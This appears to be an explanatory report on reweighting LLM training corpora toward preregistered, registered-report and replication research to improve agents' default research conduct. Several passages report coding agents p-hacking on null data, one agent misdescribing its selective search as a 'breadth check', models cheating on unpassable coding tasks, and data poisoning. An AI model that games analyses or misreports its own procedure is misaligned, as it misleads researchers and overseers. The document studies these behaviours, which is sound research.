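# Reweighting training corpora toward preregistered and replication research

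## Questionable research practices, open-science papers and the training of language models

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text, including scientific articles. In many scientific fields, researchers commonly try several analyses and publish the one that worked. In response, a literature has grown since about 2011 that includes studies with plans registered publicly in advance, replications of earlier studies, and critiques of method. One proposal for making language models more careful researchers is to give this literature more weight in training.

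The proposal matters in practice because researchers already use coding agents, language models that can read files and write and run code, to analyze data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

Suppose a researcher gives such an agent the records of a job-training trial and the hypothesis that training raises employment. The agent fits ten regressions, varying the follow-up date, the control variables and the rule for who counts as a participant. Nine give p-values above 0.05, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) The tenth gives 0.03, and the agent reports only that one. Every number in the report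 is correct and the code runs, but the reader cannot learn about the other nine regressions.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and a true effect of exactly zero on every outcome, then asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 data sets. On simulated data without effects, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. When the researchers ran Luna's finished programs on fresh data without effects, the programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Each analysis was sound on its own, and the error came from choosing it after seeing its result. The prompt told the agents to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so the high rates measure selection rather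 than concealment.

### The practices and their boundaries

A questionable research practice is a choice in analysis or reporting, short of fabrication, that makes a result look stronger than the evidence warrants. The best known is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) describe twelve ways of doing it, including testing several outcomes and reporting only the significant ones. They cite a survey of researchers in which more than 60% admitted to reporting outcomes selectively in this way.

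HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. In p-hacking, by contrast, researchers keep the hypothesis and change the analysis until the results support it. The job-training agent would be HARKing if it found an effect only among women over forty and then wrote an introduction that presented the paper as a study of older women. Stefan and Schönbrodt concede that the line between the two practices is blurred, since searching through many outcomes can count as either, depending on how conceptually different the outcomes are.

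Selective reporting means leaving out outcomes, conditions or whole studies because of their results. Outcome switching is the form that a registry can expose. Researchers register a main outcome in advance, then present a different one as the main outcome in the published article without disclosing the change.

Questionable research practices differ from fabrication in that nobody has to invent data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrates this with a real experiment. It first reports that 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and that, according to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). Everything in this report was true, but the full account, which the paper gives next, also includes 14 more participants, a third song and about ten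 other questions. The experimenters had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, and without the father's age as a control variable the p-value was .33.

Disclosed exploration also falls outside the definition of questionable research practices. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a chapter of an online textbook on evaluating interventions, allows exploration if researchers present the complete timeline of their analyses and label the unplanned ones as exploratory. An agent that runs ten regressions has not engaged in a questionable practice if it reports all ten, or if it reports one and mentions the other nine.

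These definitions do not depend on intent, which makes them easier to apply to software. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish for a significant result. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found cut-offs for a "too fast" response that ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Each cut-off is defensible, so someone can choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

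The distortion can also occur entirely in the write-up. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose the defensible approach whose result came closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals for both. Yet the first agent's written verdict on the hypothesis reversed, so an audit of its regressions alone would have missed most of the change.

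### What undisclosed flexibility does to the error rate

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive, meaning a significant result where no effect exists, one time in twenty. The chance that it does not is 0.95. If an analyst runs k independent tests and there is no true effect anywhere, the chance that all of them come out non-significant is 0.95^k, and the chance of at least one significant result is

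1 − 0.95^k.

If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is about 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An analyst who runs ten tests and reports only the best result has raised the error rate from 5% to 40%, but the error rate stated in the article is still 5%.

Tests on a single data set are rarely independent, and correlation between them lowers these figures. Two perfectly correlated outcomes amount to one test. *False positives, p-hacking and multiple comparisons*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a way to estimate the "effective number" of tests. For ten outcomes with an average correlation of 0.8, its table gives a corrected significance threshold of 0.012. Dividing 0.05 by 0.012 gives about four effective tests and a false-positive rate near 19%, compared with 40% for ten independent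 tests. The job-training agent's true error rate therefore lies between 5% and 40%, and probably well inside that range because its ten regressions share most of their data. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated selective reporting of outcomes with groups of 30 to 300 people and found that larger samples gave no protection.

Combining different kinds of flexibility raises the false-positive rate further. Simmons and colleagues ran 15,000 simulations with no true effect and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached p < .05.

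| Flexibility the analyst allows | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Dropping, or keeping, one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Statistical correction can remedy this only when the analyst knows what to correct for. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, including any the analyst would have run if the first ones had failed. Agents sometimes apply such corrections unprompted, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not restore valid error rates, because the agents had chosen which tests to correct for after looking at the data.

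The arithmetic applies to the case where no effect exists, so it can't be used to determine how much damage p-hacking has done to science. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used text-mining to look for p-hacking across disciplines. They found that it was widespread but had a weak influence relative to the real effects under study, and concluded that it probably does not drastically alter the consensus drawn from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. This is somewhat reassuring about well-studied questions, but less so about a single new finding, which is what an agent usually delivers.

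Agents also make searching through specifications quick and cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 specifications and report one, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen specification, so they had no way to detect the other 99. These review findings do not depend on the study's headline result, that agents with opposed political or scientific personas reach opposed conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced that result on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

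### Four kinds of open-science paper

The term "open-science literature" here covers methodological critiques, preregistered studies, registered reports and replication reports. Each answers a different weakness in ordinary publishing.

A methodological critique examines how a common practice misleads and proposes a remedy. *False-Positive Psychology* is the standard example. It objected that the rules of the time let authors leave out exactly the facts a reader needed, and it proposed disclosure as the remedy. It said authors should decide in advance when to stop collecting data, collect at least 20 observations per condition, list all variables and conditions, and report results with and without excluded observations and control variables. Simmons and colleagues acknowledged that these rules cannot reveal unpublished studies.

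Preregistration closes part of that gap. It is a dated public record of hypotheses and planned analyses, made before the data are seen. It began in medicine, where a 1997 US law required registration of certain drug trials and the general registry ClinicalTrials.gov followed in 2000. Psychologists took it up after 2011, mostly through a repository named the Open Science Framework, to show which analyses had been planned. But registration does not ensure that researchers follow their plans. In 2019, Goldacre and colleagues reported high rates of outcome switching, despite registration, in 76 trials that five leading medical journals had published within six weeks. Some of the journals were reluctant to print letters pointing it out.

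Registered reports go further by moving peer review earlier. Reviewers assess the question, methods and analysis plan, and the journal accepts the article in principle before any results exist. After the study, reviewers check only whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow. The psychologist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it. It addresses the incentive for p-hacking as well as the opportunity, because a null result no longer prevents publication. Registered reports contain far more null results than ordinary articles.

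Replication reports describe attempts to repeat an earlier study as closely as possible to see whether its finding holds. Before 2011, prestigious journals rarely published them. In the best-known effort, the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. About 36% of the replications produced a statistically significant result. MIT's *MASS73 Lecture 1 slides* (2022) present this figure to students with the words "let this sink in". The remaining findings were not necessarily false, because a replication can fail due to a small sample or a changed setting. Simmons and colleagues had earlier noted that failures to replicate are never conclusive. The figure also does not show how much of the shortfall came from p-hacking and how much from journals' preference for positive results.

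### Where training could act

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Developers do this in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict general text such as web pages, books, code, and journal articles. Midtraining is shorter and continues text prediction on selected documents. Post-training uses conversations, human or automated preferences, and rewarded tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent.

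Reweighting means changing how much each class of document counts in training, by repeating documents, changing how often they are sampled or applying a factor to their loss. Upweighting is reweighting that increases a class's share. Both take place during the stages when the model is trained to predict text. A model trained on many more registered reports would still go through post-training before anyone used it, and post-training could strengthen or overwrite the habits it had learned.

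The intervention targets the model's default, which is what it does in a research task when the instructions do not say which practice to follow. An instruction such as "Test whether the programme raised employment" lets researchers observe that default. "Find something compelling" puts mild pressure on the model, so the 97 out of 99 in the simulated trials is evidence about behaviour under that pressure and only indirectly about the default.

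### Knowing a norm, stating it and following it

A model knows the norm against p-hacking, for example, if it can define p-hacking or identify it in a description of someone else's study. It states the norm if it mentions the norm unprompted or describes its own work in those terms. It follows the norm if its own analysis and report comply. Knowing and stating a norm does not guarantee following it.

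People, too, sometimes cite a paper for the opposite of what it advises. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back on their 2011 paper, quote a 2012 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that cited it to defend a small sample, on the grounds that a larger one might have produced a false positive. The 2011 paper sets a minimum sample size and does not warn against large ones.

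Gunsilius and colleagues found a subtler version. They gave GPT-6-Luna, running as an agent, survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, and asked it to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent limited itself at the outset to six outcomes, and after the first regression it logged that running the rest was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". To test whether results had driven the choice, the researchers reran the agent on 1,000 subsamples of the data. It picked the same analysis in 79 of the 500 where that analysis looked at least as strong as it had originally, and in 32 of the 500 where it looked weaker. The agent was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to select the analysis on favourable data as overall. Correcting for this raised the p-value only modestly here, from 0.012 to 0.030,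 which is still below the usual threshold. But the agent had misdescribed its own procedure, and a grader who read only the intentions it stated in the log would have given it a pass.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers a looser parallel from programming. It first presented models with dilemmas that asked whether they would take dishonest shortcuts, then gave them coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, stated willingness to cheat and actual cheating were only weakly related (rank correlation .30, p = .27), though 15 points are too few to exclude a stronger link. The two did agree for some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas and never cheated in the tasks. Because the study tested programming, applying its result to data analysis is an inference.

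The question about reweighting is therefore whether a model trained on a larger share of open-science literature would search less selectively, or disclose its search more fully, without being told to. Such training would almost certainly improve the model's command of open-science vocabulary, so a measurement would have to distinguish that improvement from a change in default behaviour. Preregistration and registered reports are also concentrated in psychology, medicine and neighbouring fields, so it is unclear whether a habit learned from psychology experiments would carry over when the same model fits a climate series or compares two machine-learning systems.

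## How a scientific corpus is reweighted

To upweight the open-science literature, a developer finds the papers, labels them, chooses how much weight to give them, chooses a training stage, and trains the model. The arithmetic is simple, but this literature is tiny compared with a modern training corpus, so the outcome depends heavily on how accurately the developer labels the papers and which training stage they choose.

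### Finding and labelling the papers

Developers of language models already collect scientific papers in bulk. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a crawl that gathered 238 million PDFs. The crawl focused on academic sites and paper repositories and did not bypass paywalls. Text extraction, removal of near-duplicates and further filtering left 101 million documents containing 972 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or about 9,600 per document.

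The quality labels developers already use do not identify careful research. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. It trained its quality classifier on chat transcripts and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, so a high score means a page resembles a helpful answer. An article with a p-hacked result could score as well as a registered report.

A developer who wants open-science papers therefore needs a new label. A text search can easily find some of these papers. The final article of a registered report contains the approved protocol, which authors usually also deposit in a repository, so the text often includes a link or registration number. Clinical trials have registry numbers, and replication reports tend to have "replication" in the title. Methodological critiques lack such markers, so finding them requires a trained classifier or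 a human reader. A search for "preregistered" also wrongly returns papers that only cite preregistered work or that state they were not preregistered.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 20,000 open-science papers sit among 5 million candidates, a prevalence of 0.4%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it finds 95% of the papers that belong, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it rejects 99% of those that do not. It selects 19,000 papers that belong and 49,800 that don't, so the correct fraction of the selected set is

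19,000 / (19,000 + 49,800) ≈ 28%.

Upweighting this set would give almost three quarters of the extra weight to ordinary papers. In a pool of 101 million documents, the same 20,000 papers would make up 0.02% of the pool and less than 2% of the selection.

When only 0.4% of papers qualify, a classifier needs a specificity of about 99.96% for 90% of its selections to be correct. Narrowing the pool of candidates first is probably easier. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, counted 81 outlets that had published at least one registered report. If searching only such outlets raised the prevalence to 4%, about 80% of the original classifier's selections would be correct. A second classifier could check those selections, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Both could easily accept papers that discuss preregistration at length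 without practising it. Those are the worst papers to include by accident, because they would teach a model to use the terms of open science but not to follow its practices.

Deduplication might also delete study protocols. The Olmo 3 team removed documents that were at least 75% similar to another document, and a published protocol can overlap heavily with the finished article. If a filter like this deleted the protocol, the corpus would include what the researchers reported but not the plan to compare it with.

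### From a target share to a weight

The training loss is normally a plain average over tokens. A weighted average makes some tokens count more than others:

L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, and wᵢ is the weight of the document that contains it. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Even without the denominator, multiplying a weighted loss by a positive constant does not affect optimization, according to *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models* (2021).

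Suppose that open-science papers make up a share p of the tokens. The developer gives them weight k and everything else weight 1. The papers then contribute kp to the total weight and the other documents contribute 1 − p, so the new share s of the papers is

s = kp / (1 − p + kp).

Solving for k gives the weight that a target share requires:

k = s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s)).

Suppose there are 20,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each, which is close to the Olmo 3 average, for a total of 200 million tokens. Suppose also that the target is 1% of training, the share Tice and colleagues used in a related experiment described in the next section. In a pretraining corpus of 1 trillion tokens, the papers start at 0.02% and need a weight of about 50 to reach the target. In a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, they start at 0.4% and need a weight of about 2.5.

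The assumed supply is high for registered reports, the strictest kind of open-science paper. Chambers and Tzavella counted 483 completed reports when they wrote, although 295 journals offered the format. At 10,000 tokens each, those reports total only about 4.8 million tokens.

| Supply | Weight for a 1% share of 1 trillion tokens | Weight for a 1% share of 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 papers (assumed) | 50 | 2.5 |
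| 483 registered reports (counted) | 2,100 | 105 |

The count has surely risen since, but it would have to grow about fortyfold to reach 20,000. The best-known replication project adds only 100 studies. Most of the rest would have to be preregistered studies, many of them clinical trials, and "preregistered" is the least reliable label because of outcome switching.

It is unclear whether 1% is enough. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested models' recall of the details. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, and about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters still remembered almost none of the biographies after seeing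 each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the overall loss most, so the model learns a small source only when its share of the text exceeds a critical level. That level falls as models grow.

A research habit may be easier to learn than hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies, because the same pattern recurs from paper to paper. But Gu and colleagues saw a similar jump when the small source taught a procedure, calculating the slope between two points. Even very small shares can matter. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites a study in which a share of only 0.001% poisoned data (text that an attacker plants to corrupt a model) reliably compromised the model's outputs while its benchmark scores stayed normal. These tasks are too different to settle the right share for research conduct, so an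 experiment would have to try several.

### Ways of applying the weight

Repetition and a higher sampling rate amount to nearly the same thing, because either way the model makes more passes over each paper. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the number of passes over a scarce source as

r = h × D_total / D_target,

where h is the source's share of training, D_total is the total number of training tokens and D_target is the number of unique tokens in the source. For the midtraining example, r = 0.01 × 50 billion / 200 million = 2.5 passes.

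With a loss weight, the model instead trains on each paper at its natural frequency, but the paper's loss counts k times as much. At a given point in training, this pushes the parameters in the same average direction as sampling the paper more often, but less evenly from one update to the next. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) says that loss weights control what the training optimizes and sampling weights regulate its variance. The unevenness is large for rare text. The smaller Olmo 3 model processed about 4 million tokens per update. If the upweighted papers had a natural share of 0.02% and were 10,000 tokens each, one would appear in roughly one update in twelve. With a weight of 50, that paper would account for 11% of the update. Sampling at a 1% share would instead put about four papers into every update.

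Experimental results conflict on whether weighting the loss or resampling the data works better. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed mixture of seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics raised scores on a test of school-level maths problems from 27.67 to 38.59 and on a broad knowledge test from 31.40 to 32.27. Changing the mixture to three to one, or to equal parts, did not produce the same improvement on both tests. In *DoGE* (2023), a model trained with rescaled gradients (the direction and size of the adjustment computed from a piece of text) did worse than one trained on resampled data and worse than a baseline that weighted all sources equally. Neither experiment used a source as rare as open-science papers. For text that makes up 0.02% of the corpus, resampling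 looks safer because it avoids occasional very large updates.

Automatic methods for choosing weights offer little help. *DoReMi* (2023) trains a small proxy model, raises the weight of sources where the proxy's loss most exceeds a reference model's, and then trains the large model with the resulting weights. Li and colleagues tested a rule that adjusts weights during the main run, setting each in inverse proportion to the square root of the source's current loss. Both methods rely on how well a model predicts text and don't measure research conduct, so a developer would have to set the weight by hand and test its effect on conduct separately.

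Removing other documents raises the share of open-science papers without repeating any of them. Keeping a fraction q of the other text has the same effect on shares as giving open-science papers a weight of 1/q. To reach 1% of the trillion-token corpus this way, a developer would have to delete 98% of the other text. It is more practical to remove only some ordinary papers from fields where open-science papers exist, which changes the balance within science and leaves the web text alone.

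*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) supports selecting narrowly. In its experiments, German-language models with 350 million parameters did better after 3.6 passes over an information-dense subset than after one pass over more diverse text. Sedova and colleagues found the opposite when they filtered English web text by quality. After 30 billion training tokens, loss was 2.33 with the top 10% of documents and 2.80 with the top 1% repeated. Subset size probably explains the disagreement, since the German subset held 28 billion tokens and the top 1% of the English text held only 26 million.

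The supply of open-science papers is much closer to the smaller figure. By analogy, a developer would do better to widen the definition than to repeat registered reports many times. The wider class might include ordinary papers that share their data and code and report every analysis performed. Rewriting documents, covered in a later section, can also stretch a small supply.

A developer can tag documents by source or quality without changing their shares of the corpus. The developer puts a short label, such as "registered report", at the start of each document, and the model learns to predict the text given the label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose "control codes" identified the source of each document. A user could steer the output by starting the prompt with a code. Later researchers put quality scores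 in front of texts and prompted the model with a high score.

The drawback for research conduct is that someone has to supply the tag when the model is working, and the default is how the model behaves when nobody does. Tags may even make untagged tasks harder. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial grammars and found that, with short prompts, models trained with tags inferred a text's hidden properties less accurately than models trained without them. With longer prompts, they caught up. A one-line request to test a hypothesis is a short prompt, so tags might weaken the default that the upweighting is meant to improve, though this inference is tentative because it comes from artificial grammars.

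### How often a model can reread the same papers

Each further pass over the same text teaches a model less. Sedova and colleagues express this as an effective number of tokens,

D_T = D_target × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))],

where r is the number of passes and r₁ is a constant that they estimate from training runs. The first few passes count almost in full. After many passes, the effective number levels off at (1 + r₁) times the unique text. Beyond some point the model memorizes the documents, and its predictions for new text from the same source get worse.

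The usual rule of thumb for repeating data comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who repeated a whole dataset. As Sedova and colleagues summarize the results, up to about four passes worked almost as well as fresh data, meaningful gains continued to roughly 16 passes, and all gains ended at 40. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) suggests that such limits may not apply to carefully curated text, and cites Microsoft's Phi-4, which reportedly gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic documents.

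Upweighting open-science papers would repeat a small part of the corpus while the rest is not repeated. Three studies from 2026 examine this case. Sedova and colleagues did more than 2,000 training runs with German text, mathematics, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers as the scarce source. Li, Gu and colleagues compared four kinds of text, including medicine, in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori repeated 100 million tokens from several sources, including the biomedical database PubMed, which made up 80% of the training text.

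| Study | Repeated text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | German web text | up to 15–20 |
| Sedova and colleagues | Scientific papers, in a mixture with Wikipedia and web text | 17 (predicted) |
| Li and colleagues | Medical text | 3–4 |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Wang and Kanamori | PubMed | 11 at 200 million parameters, 8 at 520 million |

The studies differ in how long they trained and how much of the mixture they repeated, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Their findings on model size also differ. Wang and Kanamori found that the best number of passes fell as models grew. The repetition study by Li and colleagues found the same decline with a fixed amount of training data, but a mild increase when the data grew in proportion to the model. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the second setup is closer to practice.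 All three studies measure success by how well a model predicts new text from the repeated source, so the best number of passes for changing a research habit could be different.

Even so, the 2.5 passes in midtraining fall below every estimated limit in the table, and the 50 passes in pretraining exceed them all. At 20 passes, the assumed 20,000 papers would make up only 0.4% of the trillion-token corpus, and the 483 registered reports would make up about 0.2% of the 50-billion-token stage.

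Heavy repetition can also damage a model outside the repeated subject. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied the size of the repeated pool. Prediction of general text suffered most at intermediate sizes. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, which hurt performance as much as cutting training compute by a third. The 483 registered reports would form a pool of almost exactly that size. The damage should be smaller if they made up 1% of the training tokens instead of 10%, but the study did not test that share. Moderate repetition seems much safer. When Li and colleagues replaced unique mathematics text with one, two or four passes over smaller sets, predictions on news and on arXiv papers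 changed little.

### Choosing the stage and training the model

The limits on supply and repetition both favour midtraining. *Olmo 3* recommends reserving small, valuable sources for midtraining because they may have little effect in pretraining. Scientific PDFs made up 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and about 5% of its 100-billion-token midtraining stage. In a stage of that size, the assumed 200 million tokens would need about five passes to reach 1%. Upweighting by such a factor is already common. In pretraining, the Olmo 3 team upweighted arXiv papers about 2.4-fold and selected mathematical web pages about 4.5-fold.

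Later training also has more influence on what a model retains. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues trained two models on identical amounts of mathematics and general knowledge, but in opposite orders. The model trained on mathematics last scored 36.62 on the maths test, while the one trained on it first lost nearly 18 points and ended at 0.76. A habit learned early in pretraining might fade in the same way if the papers disappeared from the later data. Spreading them through all of pretraining would avoid this, but would require many more passes.

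One drawback of midtraining is that the safe number of passes may be lower than the table suggests, though 2.5 passes leaves some margin. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, toward the end of text-prediction training. Li and colleagues found in their repetition study that lowering it earlier made models overfit after fewer passes, possibly because small updates let a model fit individual documents more closely.

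The developer keeps the total number of training tokens fixed so that the upweighted model does not get more training. In the 50-billion-token example, the preregistered and replication papers grow from 200 million to 500 million tokens, so the developer has to remove 300 million tokens of other text. To test whether the kind of paper matters, the developer has to remove ordinary papers, which keeps the amount of science constant, rather than web pages, which would increase it.

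### What else changes with the weights

Selecting papers by how researchers conducted the studies also changes the corpus's mix of fields and dates. Registered reports cluster in psychology and the life sciences, so upweighting them gives the model more text about topics like reaction times and less about topics like materials. The format is young, so upweighting it also favors recent science, with newer statistical software and sample sizes typical of recent studies. Paywalls filter the corpus before any labelling begins, because a crawler that doesn't bypass them misses many subscription journals.

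A model's writing style could mislead a researcher who evaluates the effect of reweighting. Registered reports put planned and exploratory analyses under separate headings and refer repeatedly to an approved protocol. A model could learn to write this way while still searching through analyses for the best one, as GPT-6-Luna did when it described a selective search as a "breadth check".

The increase in null results may be the most serious of these side effects. Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis of 127 registered reports in which 60% reported null results, about five times the rate in regular articles. In psychology, another study found that the first hypothesis failed in 56% of registered reports and 4% of regular articles. Suppose that ordinary papers make up 5% of a training stage and 12% of them report null results. Adding registered reports at 1% of the stage would raise the null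 share among papers from 12% to 20%. The model might then learn simply that studies tend to find no effect. It would report fewer false positives on data without effects, which looks like better conduct, but it would also miss real effects.

Honest reporting is only part of the reason registered reports have a high share of null results. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors with guaranteed publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. Finished registered reports also come with better materials. Among 35 in psychology with open data and code, independent researchers could reproduce the results of 57%, compared with 31% of regular articles in an earlier analysis. A model that improved after training on registered reports might therefore have benefited from the clearer reporting and usable code rather than from the advance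 plan. Matching the ordinary papers by field, year and result would remove some of these differences, and the section on measurement describes the controls.

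## The case that training text sets a model's research habits

Finding and upweighting open-science papers is worth the effort only if the mix of papers influences how a model does research. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Questionable research practices are common in the scientific literature.
2. A model that learns to predict this literature also learns its practices.
3. Where instructions and later training are silent about a practice, the model falls back on what it learned from text.
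4. Changing the mix of papers therefore changes the model's default.

There is good evidence that the practices are common. It is much less certain what models learn from text and how much of that survives later training, because the most relevant experiments used documents about the behaviour of AI systems instead of research papers.

### How common the practices are in published work

The survey that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite and the text-mining by Head and colleagues both suggest that these practices are widespread. But a researcher who admits to selective reporting may have done it once or in every paper, so we can't tell from the survey what share of published articles is affected.

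The share of positive results is easier to count. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. The share is far lower in registered reports, as the previous section described. The difference need not come from p-hacking. Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. If every researcher analysed data honestly but left the null results unpublished, the published record would still look almost uniformly positive.

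Some evidence comes from fields with few registered reports. A review that Lee cites covered 82 articles on machine-learning methods for solving the equations that govern fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the method they were supposed to beat. A weak baseline makes a result look stronger than the evidence warrants, so choosing one fits the definition of a questionable research practice even though no p-value is involved.

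Esposito, Robredo and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis*, screened 27,140 software-engineering papers from 1994 to 2023. Roughly 90% of those with quantitative or qualitative data showed no sign of a check on the data's distribution. About a tenth of these used tests that assume a normal distribution, and 90% of that tenth did not correct for multiple comparisons. The screening relied on keyword counts and a language model, so it would miss checks that researchers performed but didn't mention.

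The same team asked 33 experienced researchers to judge excerpts from 30 of the papers, half of which it had classed as sound and half as flawed. The researchers agreed with the team's classification 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Esposito and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can't spot bad statistics, but it could also mean that the classification is open to dispute. Many of the flaws are probably honest mistakes. Leaving out a correction for multiple tests makes results look stronger, whereas choosing the wrong test can make them look stronger or weaker.

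Questionable practices therefore seem common in several fields, but none of these figures gives the share of articles that contain them. A developer who wanted to give those articles less weight in a corpus would not know how much text was affected.

### What a model can learn from an article that hides the practice

A p-hacked article leaves out the discarded analyses. The job-training report, for example, does not mention the nine other regressions, so learning to predict such text cannot directly teach a model to run ten and keep the best.

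Published articles can teach a model the usual form of a finished article, in which the introduction states a hypothesis and the results section presents one main analysis that supports it. An agent that has run ten regressions may write the most typical report, which presents only one. It would then report selectively without having learned any rule about selection. This is an inference about how text prediction works, and it suggests that the literature has more influence on what a model writes than on which analyses it runs. Other parts of the corpus, such as shared analysis code, may show the analyses that researchers tried along the way.

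A model can copy research mistakes that are visible in a paper's text. Esposito and colleagues warn that a model trained on studies that apply tests without checking their assumptions may recommend the same shortcut to its users, who then publish more such studies. They call for curated training data based on established statistical practice, which is close to the reweighting proposal. They did not test their warning by training a model or checking what existing models recommend.

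The p-hacking by agents described earlier is consistent with both this account and the rival explanation that prompts and post-training cause the behaviour, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### A skewed belief about success is not a habit of analysis

Two authors have argued directly from the state of the literature to the conduct of AI systems that do science. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap",

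Δ = P(presented as successful) − P(true or replicable),

where both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 is the replication rate from the Open Science Collaboration's project, and the 0.92 is an approximate share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful. The gap is probably smaller than 0.56, because a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Chauhan gives rough figures of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and says all three indicate only the order of magnitude.

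Chauhan then argues that an automated research system widens the gap in three stages. The system retrieves mostly positive papers, summarizes them confidently, and then its automated reviewer favors confident claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.18.

The multipliers are assumptions loosely based on related findings, such as that language models overgeneralized scientific claims in 26 to 73% of their summaries. A more cautious set of multipliers gives a product of 1.52. Because every multiplier is defined to be at least 1, the product can never show a system correcting the bias. The calculation illustrates how small distortions could compound, but whether they do would have to be measured.

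Lee makes a similar argument and proposes two experiments to test it. In the first, a researcher would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show several models only what was known when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed. The second would add records of related trials to the prompt: successes only, failures only, both, or both plus an analysis of why trials failed. Lee expects records of successes alone to make the predictions worse.

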